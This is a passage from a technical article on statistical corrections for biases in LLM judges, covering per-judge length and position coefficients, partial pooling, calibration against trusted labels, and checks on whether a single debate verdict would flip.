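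Pooling a strong judge with a group of cheap ones would therefore pull its coefficient towards a mean that doesn't suit it. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses a similar problem for leniency. It gives human and model graders separate distributions, each with its own mean and spread, so that a grader is pulled only towards others of its type. The same structure would work for style coefficients. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method, not how real graders behave.

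Partial pooling reduces the average error over all judges, but it can worsen the estimate for a judge that really is unusual. If τ is 0.2, a raw coefficient of 1.2 from 100 verdicts is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, which should happen for only about one judge in 200. An analyst should then suspect that the judge belongs to a different group, and collect more verdicts from it before accepting 0.80.

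### Why a few judges are not enough to estimate the spread

The formula treats τ as known, but the analyst has to estimate it from the judges in the study. Suppose their coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.4. Even if each coefficient were known exactly, the 95% interval for τ would be 0.21 to 2.5 with three judges, 0.24 to 1.15 with five, 0.28 to 0.73 with ten, and 0.33 to 0.50 with 50.

For the judge in the table with 25 verdicts, the partially pooled coefficient could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.11, given the range of τ for five judges. More verdicts per judge do little to narrow the interval for τ, but they make the coefficient less sensitive to τ. With 100 verdicts, it would lie between 0.87 and 1.18.

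The number of judges can also overstate how much independent evidence a study has, because models from one company often share training data and methods. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to changes in the prompt, tested 25 models from only eight vendors, one of which supplied seven. It calculates standard errors with the vendor as the unit. The researchers had retracted a claim from an earlier version because it was based on three judges from the same vendor. They also cite Kohli's finding that nine frontier judges' verdicts contained about as much independent information as two votes. That finding concerns errors in verdicts, and style coefficients may be more or less correlated, but the finding is a good reason to add a random slope for the vendor when a study includes enough vendors.

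With few judges, a Bayesian fit also depends heavily on its prior for τ. *Skewed Score* uses a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 for the variance of leniency. This puts half the probability on standard deviations above 1, which would be a very large spread for style coefficients. With three or four judges, it would be safer to report separate coefficients with their intervals, or to repeat the fit with several priors.

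### Coefficients that the verdicts cannot determine

Partial pooling helps when a coefficient is noisy, but it can't separate quality from bias, because the verdicts lack the information to do so. If each text has its own quality and a fixed style, and each topic has its own texts, the standard error of every topic's coefficient is effectively infinite. The weight w is then zero, so each topic gets the common mean, which is also undetermined. If judges read the same texts and respond equally strongly to quality, the model can estimate τ_J but not γ.

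### A random slope over ten judges

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, show how much a random slope can change a conclusion. They asked ten judge models to rate sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. Each set contained 20 one-sentence elements that one of the same ten models had chosen from a list of 200. The researchers wanted to know whether judges favour their own selections. Their regression is a useful template for style, with the length gap in place of the variable is_self:

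score ~ is_self + (1 | judge) + (0 + is_self | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection)

With a single slope for all judges, the average preference was 0.181 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23. With a random slope for each judge, the average was the same but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41, so the average over ten judges has a standard error of about 0.41/√10 = 0.13, which explains almost all of the wider interval. More ratings from the same judges would hardly narrow it, and halving its width would take about 40 judges.

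The narrow interval is valid only if all judges share the same preference. Their preferences clearly differed, as the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own selections and for others' ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Two judges gave nearly the same scores to everything, and leaving them out of the shared-slope model reduced the average preference to 0.003.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was their own or another model's, regardless of who had made it. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when told the selections were their own. The statistical model for this result has no random slope, but the published averages for each judge allow a rough check. The difference was positive for all ten judges, ranging from 0.19 to 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Treating the judges as a sample gives an interval of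 about 0.31 to 0.55 for the average difference. The label effect therefore probably holds for other judges too, whereas the evidence for self-preference without labels disappears once the statistical model allows the effect to vary by judge.

### Position terms for each judge

Omitting κ_j can create false differences between style coefficients, even if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good texts. After averaging over both orders, the fitted effect of a small difference between the texts is approximately

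(true effect)·(1 − D²)

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a judge's sensitivity to quality, and the same algebra applies to length. Suppose two judges both have a length coefficient of 0.5. One has no position preference, and the other picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time, so D = 0.8. A regression without position terms would estimate the coefficient as about 0.5 for the first judge and 0.18 for the second.

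To test the formula, Liu and colleagues estimated position effects on 594 prompts, then refitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the position term. Across 15 judges, the observed reduction in sensitivity closely matched the predicted one (a correlation of 0.99 on the log scale). Another judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time, so its verdicts contain almost no information about quality or style.

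Their model, OSCAR, gives every judge separate coefficients:

log-odds = α_j·(β_A − β_B) + κ_j + γ_j·z + φ_j·F

Here α_j is the judge's sensitivity to quality, z is the standardised logarithm of the length ratio, and F records whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. The ratio γ_j/α_j is the lead in quality that one unit of length can offset, so it is more useful than γ_j for comparing how much style distorts different judges' rankings. Adding position terms reduced prediction error (log loss) on held-out data by 14% to 23% across four datasets. These gains come from position, so they don't show that separate length coefficients improve predictions.

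*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a position effect for each judge. The effect is (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2)/4, where ℓ_1 is the log-odds of choosing text A when it comes first and ℓ_2 is the log-odds when it comes second. Subtracting removes the effect of A's quality. On SummEval the position effect was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means the judge favours the second text. A single position term for all three judges would be badly wrong for Claude. Each effect has a fixed prior centred on zero, so BayesJudge shrinks the estimates towards zero but doesn't estimate a common mean or spread from the judges.

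Zhang and colleagues suggest that length and formatting could enter the model in the same way, as features that change sign when the order changes. The length term would then measure whether the position effect depends on the length gap, not a preference for length. Text A is just as long when it comes second, so swapping the order can't separate a length preference from A's quality, whereas paired renderings can.

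### Calibrating scores for each judge

Some judges give each answer a score instead of choosing between two. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, calibrates such scores against a small set of reference ratings. For each judge and scoring rubric r, the model is

reference rating = a_r + b_r·(judge's score) + error

Partial pooling pulls each a_r and b_r towards the average over rubrics, so the estimates for a new rubric with five reference ratings also use information from older rubrics. If the slope b_r is probably below 0.3, the judge's scores barely track the reference ratings, and Morandi recommends investigating the prompt instead of correcting the scores.

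In Morandi's test, 100 reference ratings reduced the average error from 0.74 to 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 1,500 gave no further improvement. With a more flexible neural model, the error did fall as ratings were added, from 0.34 to 0.32. However, the judge was synthetic, with scores made by adding known distortions to GPT-4's ratings. The test also used only one rubric, so it doesn't show whether sharing information between rubrics helps.

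This calibration can't remove a style effect from an individual answer's score, because its only input is the judge's score. The synthetic judge gave some verbose answers an extra 0.35 points, but a verbose answer and a terse one with the same score receive the same corrected score. Adding a length term to the equation would address this, and partial pooling could apply to its coefficient too.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fitted a separate length correction to each of 33 reward models. They estimated a smooth curve f for how a model's reward varies with the number of characters. The corrected difference between two answers is

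r_1 − r_2 − [f(length_1) − f(length_2)]

On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a labeled better answer, this correction raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average and by as much as 9.22. Five models became less accurate, the worst by about one point. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character for all models gave a smaller average gain (2.18 points) and a larger worst loss (1.76 points).

The fixed penalty did worse when the reward models ranked chatbots on AlpacaEval. With Eurus-RM-7b, the penalty didn't reduce how much win rates changed when chatbots were asked to be concise or verbose. The measure of this change stayed at 37.8%, but fell to 11.8% with the model's own curve. With InternLM2-7B-Reward, the penalty lowered the rank correlation with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking from 0.89 to 0.72.

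This supports fitting each model separately, but it doesn't clearly show that the models differ in length bias. Reward models use different numerical scales, so the same penalty can matter much more for one model than for another. Dividing each model's rewards by their standard deviation first would make the comparison fairer.

Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred scored answers were enough to fit the curve. Pairwise verdicts generally require more data, since a choice between two answers contains less information than two numerical scores. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that quality is unrelated to length. The average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02 after correction, but the correction would reduce it even if the longer answers were better. For cases where the assumption fails, they add a constant so that the correction removes only part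 of the curve.

### Testing a correction on trusted labels

Trusted labels can show whether a correction improves the results for a particular judge and task. In a controlled experiment by Xu and colleagues, correction added 0.20 to 0.32 to the share of best texts recovered for five strongly biased judges. It made no difference for the seven judges that were already perfect, and it lowered the share from 0.93 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. They also report that fitting one bias model to two judges backfires when their biases differ.

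Their test compares the rankings with and without correction against a small set of trusted labels. It applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. They ran it on 60 pools of texts from five judges, drawing 100 random sets of labels for each pool. In the table, a wrong activation means the test applied the correction where style is a legitimate sign of quality, and a missed activation means it did not apply the correction where the style effect is spurious.

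| Trusted labels | Wrong activations | Missed activations | Best texts recovered where the style effect is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 in 6,000 | 78% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 in 6,000 | 66% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0 in 6,000 | 51% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0 in 6,000 | 41% | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0 in 6,000 | 49% | 0.74 |

Always correcting where the effect is spurious would recover 85% of the best texts. The test therefore protects against harmful corrections but misses many useful ones, even with 60 labels. The 6,000 decisions included no wrong activations, but they come from only 60 pools, so the test could still wrongly activate the correction in up to 6% of pools.

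The rates don't fit the stated rule very well. With five labels, the two rankings will often agree with the labels equally, and the rule would then apply the correction, so wrong activations should be common. Xu and colleagues may have used a stricter rule in practice. Anyone who adopts the test should decide in advance how to handle ties.

Choosing more carefully which pairs to label could reduce the misses. A label can favour the corrected or uncorrected result only if the two disagree on that pair. If the correction changes 10% of pairs, 40 random labels include about four useful ones. If the correction is right on 75% of the pairs it changes, an analyst would need labels for about 30 changed pairs to have an 80% probability of showing that it does better than chance. That would take around 300 labels on random pairs, or 30 on pairs chosen from the changed ones.

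Trusted labels can come from people or a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues estimate that 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times the cost of evaluating an entire pool with the cheap judge. But if the stronger judge also favours elaborate answers, its labels will make a useful correction look harmful.

### A decision procedure

1. Decide how to separate style from quality. Use paired renderings if it is possible to rewrite the texts without changing their content, and otherwise collect trusted labels. Without either, use the coefficients only to compare judges on the same texts.

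2. Show every pair in both orders, give each judge a position term, and calculate standard errors by prompt, debate or topic instead of by verdict.

3. Count the verdicts for each judge and topic. If 2/√n is already larger than the differences that matter, don't estimate that coefficient separately.

4. Fit the pooled and random-slope models and compare their predictions on held-out prompts. Hold out whole judges or topics if the correction will apply to new ones. A better overall fit doesn't show that a particular coefficient matters, so check its interval too. *Skewed Score* mentions ±0.18 in log-odds as a common limit for a negligible effect, though a large length gap can make even a small coefficient important.

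5. Use the pooled coefficient if the upper limit for τ is below the standard error of a typical judge's coefficient. Use separate coefficients for a few judges with several hundred verdicts each. Random slopes are the better choice for ten or more judges or topics, especially if some have little data. Add separate coefficients for combinations of judge and topic only if those combinations also improve held-out predictions.

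6. Test the chosen correction on trusted labels for each judge and type of task, taking the labels mainly from pairs whose result it changes. Leave the correction off where it doesn't improve agreement, and repeat the test when the judge model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes.

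## Correcting a single verdict

A leaderboard averages thousands of verdicts, so a correction that is too large for some comparisons and too small for others can still give nearly the right ranking. But a single verdict may decide a debate, and then no other errors can offset a wrong correction.

### The corrected verdict is a prediction

A style correction subtracts γ·z from the log-odds that the longer text wins, but a single verdict doesn't provide a finite value to correct. If the judge picks the longer text, the analyst has only a 1, whose log-odds are infinite, and subtracting γ·z leaves them infinite. The analyst therefore has to estimate the log-odds another way, usually with a model fitted to other verdicts.

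In Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, the corrected preference for an instruction depends on the two models' strengths and the instruction's difficulty, but not on anything specific to the two answers. Reversing the judge's verdict on that pair of answers would hardly change the corrected preference, because the verdict is only one of 805 in the fit. This suits the purpose of Dubois and colleagues, who average the preferences into a win rate. In a debate, the same calculation would estimate how often debaters like these win on topics like this one when their speeches are equally long, but it wouldn't show who won this particular debate.

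Even that estimate needs comparable cases. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model always writes more than the baseline, there is no data on how good its answers would be at the baseline's length, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The same problem arises with a debater who always speaks longer than the opponent.

It is better to get the log-odds for the pair in question from the judge. Some judge models output the probability of each possible verdict. With others, the analyst can repeat the comparison and count how often each verdict occurs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models judged each of 29 pairs 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. The majority verdict from 11 repeats matched the majority verdict from all 50 about 95% of the time.

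Estimating the log-odds takes many more repeats than finding the majority. The standard error for n repeats is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). When p is 0.60, this is 0.62 for 11 repeats and 0.29 for 50, and reducing it to 0.1 takes over 400. Many pairs also get the same verdict on every repeat. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict ten times out of ten on 76% to 82% of pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5%. Ten identical verdicts show only that the log-odds are probably above 1.05.

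The coefficient also has to be on the same scale as these log-odds. A regression over many pairs gives a smaller coefficient if it leaves out differences in quality between the pairs, for the same reason that pooling unlike judges does. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the regression will give about 0.36 for a true coefficient of 0.56. Subtracting 0.36 from the log-odds of one pair would remove too little.

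### One correction applied to three judges

The three judges in the earlier example have length coefficients of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, and their pooled coefficient is 0.36. Suppose each has a 0.60 chance of picking the longer argument in a debate where the length gap is one standard deviation, and that all the coefficients are on the right scale. Each judge's log-odds are then 0.41. Subtracting the pooled coefficient leaves 0.05, or a probability of 0.51, for all three judges.

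| Judge's own coefficient | Chance before correction | After pooled correction | After the judge's own correction | Error of the pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.20 too high |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 too high |
| −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.18 too low |

The judge at 1.2 favours length so strongly that a 0.60 chance is a poor result for the longer argument. The pooled correction removes less than a third of this judge's bias, so it leaves the longer argument slightly ahead when it should be well behind. For the judge at −0.4, the correction lowers the probability when it should raise it, because this judge prefers short arguments and still leaned towards the longer one.

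The pooled correction over-corrects when a judge's bias is in the usual direction but weaker than usual. For example, a judge with a coefficient of 0.1 and a 0.57 chance of picking the longer argument would have a 0.55 chance of picking that same argument if both were equally long. The pooled correction gives 0.48, which changes the predicted winner.

The three individually corrected probabilities average 0.50, almost the same as the pooled 0.51. A ranking with equal contributions from the three judges would therefore be about right, even though two of the three debates have errors of nearly 0.2.

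Opposite biases can also cancel in a pooled estimate. If two judges have coefficients of 0.8 and −0.8 and give equal numbers of verdicts, the pooled coefficient is zero, and an analyst might conclude that length doesn't matter. The analyst would then leave a 0.60 chance uncorrected, when it should be 0.40 for one judge and 0.77 for the other. Averaging the judges' log-odds cancels the biases if both hear the same debate, but if only one does, that judge's full bias affects the outcome.

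A debater who has lost may want to know something slightly different, namely whether length decided the verdict that the judge actually gave. Suppose the 0.60 is a prediction for debates of this kind, and extra length only ever pushes a given judge in one direction. When the longer side has won, the chance that it would have lost at equal length is

(0.60 − corrected probability)/0.60

With each judge's own coefficient, this is 48% for the judge at 1.2, 16% for the judge at 0.4 and zero for the judge at −0.4. The pooled coefficient gives 15% for all three. Even with the most biased judge, the longer side would probably still have won, because its win is some evidence that its argument was good.

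### When the longer argument has the decisive evidence

Two debates on the same topic can have the same length gap even if the extra words are padding in one and include a quotation that settles the question in the other. The correction is identical in both because the regression uses only the difference in length. For the judge at 0.4, it lowers a 0.60 chance to 0.50. In the second debate, that means discounting the best evidence either side produced.

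Using the judge's own coefficient doesn't prevent this error, and neither does using one that depends on the question, because both debates have the same topic. The judge may have handled both debates well, since judges that favour padding can still recognise a more complete answer, as they did in *Judging the Judges*. Someone has to read the extra words to find out which kind of debate it is.

### Measured gains and losses

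The table shows how correction changed the share of each pool's five best texts that Xu and colleagues recovered, for the judges where it made a difference. The last row is their simulated judge with no bias.

| Judge | Pools | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
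| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Simulated unbiased judge | – | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The five strongly biased judges, from Llama to GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.20 to 0.32 from correction, but only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because the other three judges had too few pools. The loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 is small, since the corrected ranking recovered 13 of the 15 best texts across three pools instead of 14. The simulated loss is better evidence that correction makes the ranking worse when there is no bias to remove. Showing each pair in both orders and taking the majority did not help the five biased judges, whose average stayed at 0.61.

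These figures describe selected sets, and most individual comparisons don't affect them. A pool of 30 texts has 435 pairs, but only 125 pair one of the best five with one of the rest. A correction could get the winner wrong in many of the other 310 without changing which texts are selected. The correction altered the predicted verdicts even where it left the selection unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a coefficient of 0.46, it lowers an elaborate text's predicted chance of beating an equally good terse one from 0.61 to 0.50.

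The LLMBar results are more relevant to a single debate because they count individual pairs. But the rise to 86% agreement with human labels on the Neighbor subset is a net change. The correction could also have made some right verdicts wrong, in up to 14% of that subset's pairs.

### Checking whether the verdict flips

The analyst can recompute the verdict for every plausible value of the length coefficient γ instead of relying on one estimate. If L is the log-odds that the judge picks the longer argument and z is the length gap, the corrected log-odds are L − γ·z. When the longer side is ahead, the predicted winner changes once γ exceeds L/z.

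| Chance of picking the longer argument | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Each cell gives the coefficient at which the verdict flips. If the plausible range for the coefficient lies entirely below that value, the verdict stands. If the range lies entirely above it, that suggests length decided the debate. If the range includes the value, it is unclear whether length decided the debate. Verdicts in the last two cases need review.

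In the example, correction flips the verdict if the judge's coefficient is above 0.41. With 100 earlier verdicts from each judge, a coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.2, so the plausible range extends about 0.4 on either side. For the judge with a coefficient of 1.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.6, so the verdict flips at every value in it. For the judge at 0.4, the range is 0 to 0.8, so the verdict could flip or stand. For the judge at −0.4, the verdict stands. The pooled coefficient of 0.36 is just below 0.41, so a check that used it alone would let all three verdicts stand.

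The range should cover more than sampling error. Without paired renderings or trusted labels, part of the fitted coefficient may reflect quality, so the range should extend down towards zero, and also upwards if weak debaters tend to ramble. For a judge with no earlier verdicts, the range has to reflect the spread between judges, so a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would give a range of about −0.4 to 1.2. The uncertainty in L also matters. With 50 repeats and a standard error of 0.2 for the coefficient, the corrected log-odds in the example have a standard error of about 0.35.

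The check need not flag most verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that an open-weight judge gave probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, or log-odds between −1.39 and 1.39, on 43% of pairs. If the two texts differ by one unit of style, a style coefficient between −1.39 and 1.39 can't reverse the verdicts on the other 57%.

### Judging flagged debates again

The most direct follow-up is to rewrite the two arguments to the same length and format and judge them again. The rewrite keeps every claim, and a person checks that nothing of substance was lost. When Hu and colleagues gave the judge model their length-matched baseline answers, its win rates came within 1.2 points of the human raters' for all three writing instructions, closer than the length-controlled rates did.

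These are still averages, and two judges with win rates of 55% and 56% could in principle disagree on as many as 89% of the pairs. Hu and colleagues describe one individual case, an instruction to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a long-winded answer to the concise baseline, while people preferred the baseline. GPT-4 and people agreed when the long-winded answer was compared with a different, longer baseline, but that doesn't show which of the first two answers was better.

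In a debate, trying several versions would be safer. The analyst can shorten the longer argument, lengthen the shorter one without adding reasons, and compare each result with the original verdict. If the same side wins every time, length probably didn't decide the debate. If the longer side loses once its argument is shortened, the cut may have removed padding or evidence. Restoring the key evidence and cutting something else would help show which. Rebuttals limit what the analyst can cut, because a reply makes no sense without the claim it answers.

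A second judge can also help, especially one with a different style coefficient. If a judge that dislikes length also picks the longer argument, a taste for length can't explain its verdict. But judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judge models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With an average correlation r between the errors of n judges, the number of independent votes is about

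n/(1 + (n − 1)·r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes, and two judges with the same correlation are worth 1.44. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, which makes a pair worth between 1.72 and 1.25 votes, so the analyst's choice of second judge matters. Choosing one from a different developer does not guarantee independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model family did not explain the shared errors of ten judges, whose unanimous votes contained only about 3.5 judges' worth of evidence.

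### Deciding which verdicts to trust

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, rank a panel's verdicts by risk without using labels. Their model predicts each judge's log-odds on an item from the other judges' responses. The risk score rises when the panel is nearly split, when judges are unsure or confidently contradict the prediction, and when a change in answer order or grading instructions would shift the predicted probabilities. This last component resembles the flip check, because the same shift in log-odds changes the probability more when a verdict is close.

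On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict of 17 judges differed from the human choice 34% of the time. In the half that the method ranked as least risky, the rate was 19.5%, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler measures. The method also flagged a wrong verdict that the judges had reached unanimously, because that verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Ba and colleagues did not vary length, but a padded version of each text could serve as another test condition. Human choices would be a poor standard for that test, since a judge that shares the voters' taste for long answers would count as correct.

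In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) go further and limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. They average the judge's probabilities over both orders and accept a verdict only if the average is far enough from one half. They use a set of labelled comparisons to choose this threshold. For a target error rate of 10%, the rule allows at most one error among 20 accepted verdicts in that set, or nine among 100. In their tests, the error rate on new comparisons was 9.7% to 9.9%.

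The guarantee holds only on average, and only if new debates resemble the labelled ones. Checking both orders doesn't reveal a length preference, so the errors may be concentrated in debates with a large length gap. If a tenth of the accepted debates have such a gap and the error rate in the rest is 5%, the error rate in that tenth could be as high as 55% without breaking the overall limit of 10%. An analyst who expects large gaps should calibrate separately on debates that have them.

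### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a formal guarantee that needs no human labels. They measure how much a judge's scores for a fixed batch of comparisons move when, for example, a language model reformats an answer. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add a little random noise, so that

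P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

M(D) is the list of adjusted scores for the batch, and M(D′) is the list after a random change in presentation. The bars denote the distance between the two lists, τ is the tolerance and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The guarantee therefore concerns how far the whole list moves, and doesn't ensure that any score is correct or that the right side won. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about absolute accuracy.

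Shrinking replaces each score s with α·s + (1 − α)·μ, where μ is the central value. A small enough α can meet any tolerance. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, for example, a judge whose list of scores typically moves by one point needs an α below about 0.035. But any positive α keeps the scores in the same order. Suppose padding raises an argument's score from 2.8 to 3.4, and the opponent's score is 3.0. With μ = 3 and α = 0.035, the argument gets 3.014 with padding and 2.993 without it, while the opponent stays at 3.000. Padding moves the score by only 0.021 but still changes who wins.

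The noise doesn't solve this. The method sets only an upper limit on the noise, so shrinking alone would satisfy the guarantee. For a batch of 500 scores with these settings, the noise's standard deviation is at most about 0.014. The noise may reverse a close result, but only at random, regardless of which side the bias favoured.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard-Auto, and the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. They present this as evidence that the method preserves the judge's signal. But if formatting had made the original ranking wrong, a high correlation would mean the method had preserved that error too. The guarantee is more useful where the size of a score matters, such as when scores are used as rewards in training, because it stops a change of style from producing a large change in reward.

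For a single debate, the aim is to limit the chance that a change of style would change the winner. An analyst can estimate this chance directly by restyling the arguments at random and judging each version. If the winner stays the same in 30 out of 30 versions, the chance is probably below 10% for the kinds of restyling tested.
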